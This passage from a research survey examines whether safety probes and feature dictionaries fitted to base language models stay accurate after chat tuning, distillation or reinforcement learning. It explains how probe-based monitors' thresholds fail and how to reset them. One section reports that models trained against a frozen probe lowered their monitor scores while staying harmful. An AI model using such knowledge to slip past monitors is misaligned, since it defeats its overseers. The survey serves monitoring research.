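The anchors do matter between unrelated models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same size, yet standard probes moved from one to the other performed at chance on trivia questions, while anchored probes transferred well. The method still failed on GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in the mathematics test that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Probes from other models had an AUC of only 0.52 when predicting whether its solutions would be correct, although a probe fitted to it reached 0.79. Bakker and Louizos suggest that its mixture-of-experts design may be responsible. Another possibility is that they took the reading 128 tokens into each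 solution, when a model that reasons at length has barely begun.

### A privacy probe on an instruction-tuned model

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested whether a probe fitted to a base model still works on its chat version. Their probe detects attempts to make an AI agent disclose information to the wrong person, such as medical details meant for a doctor. They fitted it to Qwen2.5-7B at each layer and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Accuracy fell at most layers but held up at several later ones, and results were similar for the 14-billion-parameter model. They recommend retraining such probes after any fine-tuning, since this takes little compute.

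Shire and Kim got a different result for harmfulness on the same pair of models. Their probe's AUC went from 0.909 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.913 on the instruction-tuned version. The results may differ because the probes detect different concepts or because the studies use different measures. Das and Fioretto report accuracy, which can fall when all the scores shift together, even if their ranking stays the same.

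The training data may also have made the probe fragile. The 16,000 examples combine only 80 distinct prompts with 200 customer profiles, and the same prompt could appear in both the training and test sets with different profiles. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly by detecting the wording of those 80 prompts. Many directions would do that equally well, and fitting the probe would not favour the ones that the model's later training preserves.

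### Why the distilled models lost so little

The amount of training can't explain the difference, because distillation involved far more of it. Within the LoRA studies, more training did not reliably do more damage either. Bakker and Louizos found no consistent difference when they doubled the examples from 256 to 512. Shire and Kim predicted that accuracy losses would grow between 25 and 400 steps, but the losses did not grow. In their runs, the average activation of harmless prompts had moved about twice as far after 25 steps as after 400.

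Other differences are more promising. The table compares Duan's experiment with the one on distilled models.

| Difference | Duan | Tsatsos | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Instructions, refusals or removal of private information | Responses from DeepSeek-R1, mostly reasoning | In part |
| Prompt format | Chat | Raw text | Not separately |
| Token position | Final token | Average of the last eight | In part |
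| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | Chosen on training prompts | Yes, on chat models |
| Concept | Four concepts | Harmful requests | Yes, on LoRA fine-tunes |

The concept being probed probably explains much of the gap. On XSTest, which both studies used, Duan's probes lost a median of only 0.005, close to the result for distillation. But the concept can't explain all of it, because standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 on the same prompts in Bakker and Louizos's experiment. They averaged over layers and fine-tuned only on refusals, while Duan reports a median over all twelve updates, so a few badly affected layers would show up more in Bakker and Louizos's figures.

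For some concepts, how much accuracy a probe loses depends on the content of the training data. Duan's harmfulness probe lost much of its accuracy after training on refusals but only 0.017 after training on privacy. DeepSeek documents no training on refusals for its distilled models, so distillation may have done little to shift the harmfulness direction in particular. Training on a related concept does not always degrade a probe, however, since the refusal-compliance probe stayed comparatively stable even when Duan trained the model to refuse.

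Choosing a good layer avoids the worst failures, but poor layers alone would not produce large drops in nearly half of all fine-tuned cells. Shire and Kim chose each probe's layer using the old model, and at those layers no released update changed the AUC by more than 0.006. At other layers the AUC fell by as much as 0.106, but in eight of ten comparisons the drop stayed below 0.05 at every layer.

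Token position is the explanation with the most support from other work. Laubrock's frozen probes also lost more accuracy at the last token of the prompt than on the text itself. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2. When they averaged activations over the user's message, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.973 to 0.976. When they used the last position of the chat template instead, it fell by up to 0.048. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token position, because they also reselected the layer and weight penalty, and only the SFT model received the chat template.

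The effect of prompt format is hard to separate from that of token position. Duan gave both versions of each model the same chat format, so a change of format did not cause the losses. But the format determines the final token, which in a chat prompt is usually a marker just before the model's reply, and fine-tuning on replies could have its strongest effect there. Duan's probes also lost more on the model's responses than on prompts (0.082 against 0.030 in a small test of 12 cells), which is relevant to reasoning models.

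Shire and Kim's LoRA runs suggest that how activations are read matters more than whether the model was trained with LoRA or distillation. They fine-tuned a base Mistral-7B, gave it raw text, and averaged activations over all tokens at a chosen layer, much as Tsatsos did. The median loss was 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells. But the model, prompts and training data also differed, and Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained.

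Applying Duan's four probes to DeepSeek's distilled models, at both token positions and in both formats, would test most of these explanations at once. The probe for private information would be the most informative, because it was the most fragile under LoRA and no one appears to have tried it on a reasoning-trained model.

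## Why a fixed threshold can fail when the ranking survives

A probe that still ranks prompts well after an update can stop working as a monitor. A monitor flags every prompt that scores at or above a threshold, which the operator usually sets to flag only a small share of harmless prompts, such as 1%. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the formula for the AUC contains no threshold, so an operator can't tell from a good AUC how many false alarms to expect.

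A fixed threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. In one of Gao's tests, monitors predicted whether an AI agent was about to do something unsafe. One had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two others, with thresholds chosen for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. On the base models, Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

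False alarms also add up when a monitor takes many readings. Gao calculates that ten independent readings with a 5% false-positive rate each would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate on each of 100 reasoning steps would flag 63% of harmless transcripts if the steps were independent. Steps in the same transcript are related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

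### How a shift changes the false-positive rate

Suppose that, after an update, the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At a threshold $T$, the false-positive rate is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ before the update, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the flagged share rises to $1 - \Phi(1.03)$, or 15%. At 10,000 harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 100 to about 1,500.

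Suppose the harmful prompts originally had a mean score of 2 and the same spread. The probe's AUC is 0.92 both before and after the update, because the update raises every prompt's score by the same amount. The share of harmful prompts that the probe catches rises from 37% to 83%. The update has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1.3.

If the update instead subtracts 1.3 from every score, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.01% and the probe catches only 5% of harmful prompts. An operator might be slower to notice this failure, because nobody has a reason to complain about fewer alarms.

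A change in spread can have the same effect as a shift. Multiplying every score by 1.5 and then adding 0.8 also raises the false-positive rate to about 15% and leaves the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

### Tests on public model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured how often this happens. They trained probes for harmful prompts on one model, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both to the model's successor. They covered 16 updates between public models and repeated two on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. The table shows how the false-positive rate changed.

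| Update | Tests | New false-positive rate divided by old | Largest AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 8 | 1.6 to 17.4 | 0.0058 |
| Base model to newer base model | 1 | 3.2 | 0.0002 |
| Chat model to newer chat model | 4 | 0.06 to 2.3 | 0.0043 |
| Base model to SFT model | 1 | 5.9 | 0.0030 |
| SFT model to DPO model | 2 | 0.8 to 1.05 | 0.0007 |
| DPO model to final model | 2 | 0.9 to 1.06 | 0.0001 |

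The largest rise was between Mistral-7B and its chat version, where the rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 for this update because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts.) The probe's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, while the share of harmful prompts it detected rose from 40% to 79%. These figures are close to those in the example above.

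Between the first two versions of Mistral's chat model, the scores moved the other way. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Its AUC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed both failures.

Overall, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Four of the ten were close to an exact doubling, so dividing the prompts differently could have put them below it. With a threshold set for 5% instead of 1%, the rate at least doubled in only five tests, but the resulting rate can still be high. In the worked example, a shift of 1.3 would raise a 5% rate by a factor of only seven, but the new rate would be 37%. Small neural networks trained on the same activations can fail in the same way.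 Their false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine tests that began with a base model and used raw text.

None of the successors is a reasoning model. The closest are OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, in the last row of the table, which both finish their post-training with RLVR. The false-positive rate changed by less than 10% during RLVR, which is consistent with the small effect of reinforcement learning on the harmful-request direction in the SimpleRL-Zoo models. But both models had already been through SFT and DPO, and neither learned to reason at length.

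In the table, thresholds seem to fail mostly when the update starts from a base model, and *The Base Case* reported the same pattern. Shire and Kim warn against reading their own results this way because the prompt format also differed. In most tests that started from a base model, both models received raw text, while the chat models in the other tests received their usual chat format. The step from OLMo 2's base model to its SFT version changed both the format and the weights, so either could have caused the rise.

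For distilled reasoning models, the main evidence is Tsatsos's finding that the probes flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts after distillation. But nobody had set those probes' threshold to give a particular false-positive rate. It would be easy to repeat Shire and Kim's test on the same distilled models.

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the auditor checks. In the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. In the Mistral update, the probe at one middle layer went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe prompts to flagging 48%.

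### How much the mean and spread explain

To test whether changes in mean and spread account for these results, Shire and Kim used a version of the model that does not assume normal scores. If the harmless scores had mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, each old score $s$ becomes

$$\mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

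They then counted how many of these adjusted scores reached the old threshold and compared the result with the actual false-positive rate after the update.

For the nine updates in the second half of the study, they tried this at seven layers each and recorded their predictions before they had any scores to evaluate. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of the 63 cases. That percentage overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate hardly moved in 41 of the cases, and a model that always predicted no change would have got those right too. The prediction was close in 17 of the 22 cases where the rate did move, compared with nine for a version that allowed only a shift, with no change in spread.

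The difference was larger in the first half of the study, where all the updates started from base models. Among 120 cases in which the false-positive rate changed, using both the mean and the spread gave a close estimate of the new rate 86% of the time, compared with 27% for a shift alone. The simple shift in the worked example shows how a threshold can fail, but real updates usually stretch or compress the scores as well. The model also explains these changes only after the fact, because it takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

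A shift in the activations changes a linear probe's scores only if part of the shift lies along the probe's weights, and the content of the training data affects how large that part is. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either ordinary instructions from Alpaca or safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Measured in units of each coordinate's standard deviation, the average activation of harmless prompts moved 29 units with the ordinary instructions and 51 with the safety data. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041, but the component along the probe was about −0.04 for the ordinary instructions and 2.1 for the safety data.

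At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after training on ordinary instructions and 21 times after training on safety data. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. They did only one training run per dataset at each length, but a cosine of 0.041 is more than three times the average for a random direction, so chance is not a very convincing explanation.

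### Setting the threshold again

The simplest repair is to keep the probe and change the threshold. An auditor runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model, applies the old probe, and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of the new scores reach. In the worked example, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.63. The auditor needs only the stored prompts and access to the new model's activations, without any harmful examples or new labels.

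In the nine tests from the first half of the study, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. Realignment maps did not reliably restore the rate. But the new threshold does not always bring back the old detection rate. For the Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% that the probe had caught on the base model. In the tests on other models, the share stayed close to its old value or above it.

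The stored prompts have to come from the same population as the prompts the monitor will see. Their number matters too. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual prompts can move it. If the target is a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$, and $m$ independent harmless prompts are available, the chance that none of them falls in the top $\alpha$ of the distribution is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Gao therefore requires at least

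$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

prompts before setting any threshold, where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of missing the target. For a 5% target and a 5% risk, this is 59 prompts. For a 1% target it is 299. An auditor with 1,000 prompts who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 1% would have to use about the fifth-highest score, not the tenth, and would catch fewer harmful prompts as a result.

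Shire and Kim found that using the new model's unlabelled traffic instead of the stored prompts can be worse than doing nothing. One method recomputes the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardise activations. The original values came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the mean lay halfway between the two classes. Traffic is mostly harmless, so recentring on it moves the harmless prompts up to where that midpoint used to be. If the classes are two standard deviations apart, this is a shift of one standard deviation, which would raise a 1% false-positive rate to about 9%. The measured false-positive rates were 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other, where the classes were further apart.

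Another method adjusts the threshold so that the probe always flags the same share of traffic. This works if the mix of traffic stays the same. But when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, they took up most of the permitted flags and pushed the threshold up. The probe then caught only 21% to 23% of the harmful prompts on the first dataset.

Stored prompts are less useful for a deception probe because the harmless examples are the model's own honest answers, so the new model has to generate its own. Honest answers should still usually be easier to collect than the examples of deception that refitting the probe would also require.

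### When the probe is part of the training objective

In all of these updates, the developers trained the models without using the probe. If the probe supplies the training signal, training changes the scores directly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, proposed two ways to train against a probe and raised the concern that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

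*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this worry with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The harmfulness experiments used two chat models that comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B whose refusals the researchers had removed and an early Mistral 7B. For dishonesty they used Qwen3-14B, which could already reason at length. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA for 30 or 50 steps on its own responses. With a single linear probe at one layer, a token whose activation had the score $z$ added

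$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

to the training loss, where a positive $z$ means harmful or dishonest. A token with a score of 0.5 costs 1.5, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing. A second term penalised the model for changing its answers to ordinary instructions.

The loss treats responses to harmful and harmless prompts alike, so training can satisfy it by lowering every score by the same amount. Training with a frozen probe came close to this. It lowered the average scores of both harmful and harmless responses, and the harmful average crossed the probe's boundary at zero. The loss went to zero, but the models remained harmful, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two classes also stayed separable. Fresh linear probes had AUCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before it.

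The threshold fails here as it does when an ordinary update shifts probe scores downward, except that the loss directly rewarded this shift. Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle-solving model is a related case, although its probe scores rose because its writing style changed.

When the researchers instead refitted the probe after each training step, its weights turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction. Some of this turn could come from instability in the fitted weights rather than a rotation of the concept itself. The refitted probe still separated the classes after turning that far, so a large angle did not mean that the concept had become unreadable.

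Updating the probe also reduced the models' harmfulness substantially and raised Qwen3-14B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each supervised layer, and to 0.75 with a set of them. The honest answers stayed coherent, but the models almost never refused harmful requests outright. Many responses instead treated the request as something innocent (one answered a question about a bomb with a chicken recipe) or became incoherent.

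New linear probes trained on these models still worked, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. On MASK itself, probes already detected dishonesty poorly, and the AUC went from 0.73 to between 0.69 and 0.72. These are the best values over all layers, so they are slightly too high. The results support refitting a probe after this kind of training, but they don't show that an auditor could have kept using the original.

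Some developers avoid the problem by applying the probe to a model other than the one being trained. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training a model to write useful tasks, using a reward from a probe on a frozen reference model. The reward depends only on the text of the task, so a shift in the trained model's activations can't raise it.

Ordinary reasoning training, whether by RLVR or distillation, has no term that rewards movement along the probe's weights, so any such movement is a side effect. It can be tiny, as it was in the last stage of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

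The shift can also be large if the reward happens to concern the concept the probe detects. Bottman and Oblomkov did not use their probe in the reward, but they rewarded the model for bluffing about derivability, which the probe detected. The old threshold then failed on most of the underivable puzzles. A reward for correct mathematics is less closely related to harmful requests than that reward was to derivability, which is a reason to expect smaller shifts in a harmfulness probe. Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model would test this directly.

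## Whether a preserved direction still does the same work

A frozen probe can keep its accuracy on a later model even if that model uses the probed direction for a different purpose. Nabi separates three properties. A distinction is decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations. Its direction is stable if the same vector still separates the classes after training. The direction is mechanistically stable if the same computation in the model still depends on it. Nabi did not test mechanistic stability, and notes that a stable direction could have no causal role. Most studies of probe transfer do not test it either, apart from a few steering experiments with directions for truth and refusal.

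### An example

Suppose that in both the base model and its reasoning-trained successor, the activation is $(0, 1)$ after a sound step in a solution and $(2, 1)$ after a mistaken one. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ then has an AUC of 1 on both models, and the two models' directions have a cosine of 1.

The models differ only in how their later layers use the activation $x$. Let the log-odds of writing "Wait" instead of carrying on be $u \cdot x - 4$. In the base model, $u = (0, 1)$, so the log-odds are −3 after either kind of step, a probability of 5%. In the successor, $u = (3, 1)$, so the log-odds are still −3 after a sound step but +3 after a mistaken one, a probability of 95%. Training has connected an existing direction to a new behaviour, so adding $(2, 0)$ to the activation after a sound step raises the probability from 5% to 95% in the successor but leaves it at 5% in the base model.

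The probe detects mistakes equally well in both models, but its score doesn't predict the next word in the base model and almost completely predicts it in the successor. Training could also remove such a connection, so that a probe can still read a direction while the model acts on something else. An auditor who only wants to classify requests just needs the probe to be accurate on the new model, but one who wants to predict or change the model's behavior also needs to know whether the connection has changed.

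### The backtracking experiment

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this example in real models. The paper studies backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another, and compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it.

They had the distilled model reason through 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same text through both the base model and the distilled model. For each model, they computed a vector by averaging the activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracting the average over the whole dataset. This window usually fell at the start of the previous sentence, before any word like "wait" had appeared. The vectors worked best at around layer 10 of 32, where their cosine similarity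 was about 0.74, an angle of 42°.

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the share of "wait" and "hmm" in the distilled model's output rose about as much as with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. Adding the mean activation, or vectors for deduction or for setting up a problem, had much less effect on the distilled model, although random noise had some effect. The base vector didn't directly favour the tokens for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some more abstract concept, and that reasoning training made that concept an input to a new behaviour.

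The evidence that the vector works in the distilled model is good, although the word count somewhat overstates the effect. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking. At the highest steering strength checked this way, it classified only 48% as backtracking, so some of the extra "wait"s probably didn't mark backtracking.

The null result in the base model is harder to interpret. Suppose the base model in the example above had the successor's connection, $u = (3, 1)$, but an offset of −11 instead of −4. Steering would raise its log-odds of "Wait" from −10 to −4, the same gain of 6 as in the successor, but the probability would still be under 2%, so a count of such words would barely change. Measuring the change in log-odds would show whether the base model lacks the connection or starts from a very low probability.

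The vector was a poor detector of backtracking, which is the most important result for a base-trained probe. It was active across much of the text, and backtracking sometimes happened without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that the distilled model combines. A direction can therefore survive training and strongly affect behaviour without being a useful probe, so a probe's accuracy needs to be measured even when steering succeeds. An auditor also shouldn't assume that a score predicts the same behaviour in both models. High readings on this direction came with no backtracking in the base model, even if they predict it in the distilled one.

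This was one pair of models, and the later one learned by imitation.

### Models trained only by reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have repeated the backtracking test on a model trained by RLVR alone. One obstacle is that many such models rarely write "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models. When the base model did not already use "wait" to mark reflection, the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens in most runs, even as accuracy rose. A count of "wait" would miss any backtracking these models express in other words.

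The nearest substitute is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, in which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. For each of nine model pairs, they grouped the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. They then optimised one vector per kind so that adding it to the base model's activations made the reasoning model's next token more likely.

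In the final test, the base model writes the solution on its own as long as both models prefer the same next token. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of reasoning is needed, and the matching vector steers the base model. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for three successors of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Successor | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Successor | Share of gap recovered |
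|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three test sets, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The abstract gives 11% for distilled models, but the detailed results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones.

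The controls show that the choice of vector matters. On two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Applying the vector for a randomly chosen kind of reasoning recovered 20% to 28%, and random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

The contrast between training methods may also arise because reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its base, as it did in the SimpleRL-Zoo models, and a few vectors can make up a small difference more easily than a large one. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor recovery for distilled models could reflect the limits of their optimisation. They also searched for vectors that would work in the base model, which doesn't show that the reasoning model uses the same vectors. The experiment supports the idea that the base model already has the abilities, but it is weaker evidence that any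 particular direction kept its function.

Another experiment supports the "when" part without using activations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, replacing its token with the trained model's top choice only where the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit. The trained model's advantage evidently came from a small number of well-timed choices, though one can't tell from its tokens which internal directions produced them.

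Steering vectors also transfer between related models to some degree. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning and found that the vectors often kept part of their effect when moved to a closely matched model. The paper interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the underlying directions.

### Learned dictionaries of features

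A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to look for many concepts at once without choosing them in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, usually called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $f_j$, the strength of feature $j$, is zero for almost all features on any given token. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. A dictionary trained on a base model and applied to its successor is much like a frozen probe for thousands of concepts.

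Tsatsos summarises the best-known test of this, in which Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. It adds that some individual features may transfer even when the dictionary as a whole transfers poorly.

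The old directions can still describe the new activations well even if individual features are active on different text than before. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that many features change in this way. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Reconstruction was about 7% to 8% worse for chat models on chat conversations than for base models on ordinary text. Most of this came from the change of text, which made reconstruction about 5% worse even in the base models. Switching to the chat model added only 2% to 3%.

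Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both models and looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. On these tokens, the features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. Each dictionary uses 100 features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67. They call this *feature drift*, meaning that the dictionary stays useful but its features become active in different contexts. The size of the effect is uncertain because they deliberately chose tokens on which the models differed and gave no baseline for how much the set of active features would change after a small random disturbance.

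Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing, because it tests what the features do. They picked the 64 features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The match was rough (cosine 0.51), but removing the combined direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. They then repeated the test with the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model. Only five features were in both sets, and removing the combination of all 64 base-model features left about 70% of responses safe.

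The base model's dictionary thus contained directions that the chat model uses to refuse, but most of these were not the ones that marked harmful requests in the base model. A probe built on the base model's features might still recognise a harmful request in the chat model without reading the features that cause a refusal. The two models were also given different prompt formats, which could explain some of the mismatch.

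There seems to be no equivalent test of a base model's dictionary on a reasoning-trained model. In the closest work, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints from GRPO training on mathematics. About ten features accounted for much of the change, which was largest in the late layers. The features that became more active mostly marked formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of equations.

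Adding those features to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format. The trained model scored 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. According to the abstract, steering accounts for about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but much of that gain came from the model learning to present its answers correctly. Du, Tang and colleagues also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered little of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on using such features at the right moments, which a constant vector can't reproduce.

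### Dictionaries shared between two models

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ for a given token but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction has zero length, researchers have usually treated the feature as new in the later model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The standard method keeps the dictionary sparse by adding a penalty for every active feature,

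$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If a feature matters a little in the base model and a lot in the chat model, the crosscoder can lower its total loss by setting the base direction to zero, even though the base model still represents the concept. It can also rebuild the concept in the base model from other features. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed a check for these two errors.

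Minder and colleagues got better results by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Most of the features this version labelled as exclusive to the chat model were genuine, including ones for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers. Chat training therefore does seem to add some concepts, but far fewer than the standard method suggested.

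They also found pairs of features in the standard crosscoder that pointed in exactly the same direction, although one belonged only to the base model and the other only to the chat model. Feature drift could produce such pairs. A crosscoder feature has the same strength in both models, so the crosscoder needs two features to represent a direction that each model uses on different text.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025), the main crosscoder study of distilled reasoning models, compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their base models. Most features were shared, but some appeared to be unique to the distilled models, including ones for self-correction and for checking a calculation. The study used the penalty that Minder and colleagues later criticised, so some of the seemingly unique features may exist in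 the base models too.

Baek and Tegmark also tested function by switching off features that are active on words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The distilled model's scores for those words dropped significantly, while the base model's hardly changed. Like Ward and colleagues, they failed to make the base model correct itself by steering. Because Baek and Tegmark measured token scores instead of counting words, the low starting probability of "Wait" is less of a problem. But they switched off only features with a longer direction in the distilled model than in the base, so the intervention removed more from the distilled model by design. The result agrees with the backtracking study but is not a clean replication.

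### Reused concepts or new roles

Ward and colleagues believe that reasoning training reuses old directions and gives them new roles, so the two ideas are compatible. Researchers disagree about how much of the mechanism around a direction existed before training. Venhoff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning reuses whole mechanisms and changes only their timing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* similarly describes SFT on reasoning as repurposing shared features and suppressing some that only the base model used. Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training changes when old features are active. Baek and Tegmark go furthest, arguing that distillation creates some directions the base model never had.

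An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by intervening on a direction from the base model in the reasoning-trained model. The table shows the expected result under each possibility, assuming the frozen probe works in all of them.

| Intervention in the later model | Direction has the same job | Direction has a new job | Model no longer uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | same effect as in the base model | an effect the base model lacks | no effect |
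| Remove the direction | harms the same behaviour as in the base model | harms a new behaviour | no effect |

Ward and colleagues only added the backtracking direction, which shows that it can cause backtracking but not that the distilled model normally relies on it. Removing the direction while the model generates text would test that. A null result would need a control, because the base direction and the distilled model's own direction are 42° apart. Removing one leaves 67% of the other's length, and the model might still use what remains. Removing the distilled model's own direction as well would show whether this rotation had hidden an effect.

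Patching could then locate the change. Researchers would run the same text through both models, copy the base model's activations at layer 10 into the distilled model, and let its later layers finish the computation. If the distilled model still tended to write "Wait" in the right places, the base model's early layers would already supply what is needed, and training would have changed what the later layers do with it. If it stopped, training must have changed the distilled model's early layers to supply something new. Laubrock's swaps between base and SFT models suggest that such patching is practical.

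Qwen3-4B-Base and the version that Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained would be a good first pair for studying RLVR alone, because the training used no reasoning text from a stronger model. The pair also offers a new behaviour to explain, since the base model writes "Wait" about 0.3 times per response and the trained model writes it 5.7 times.
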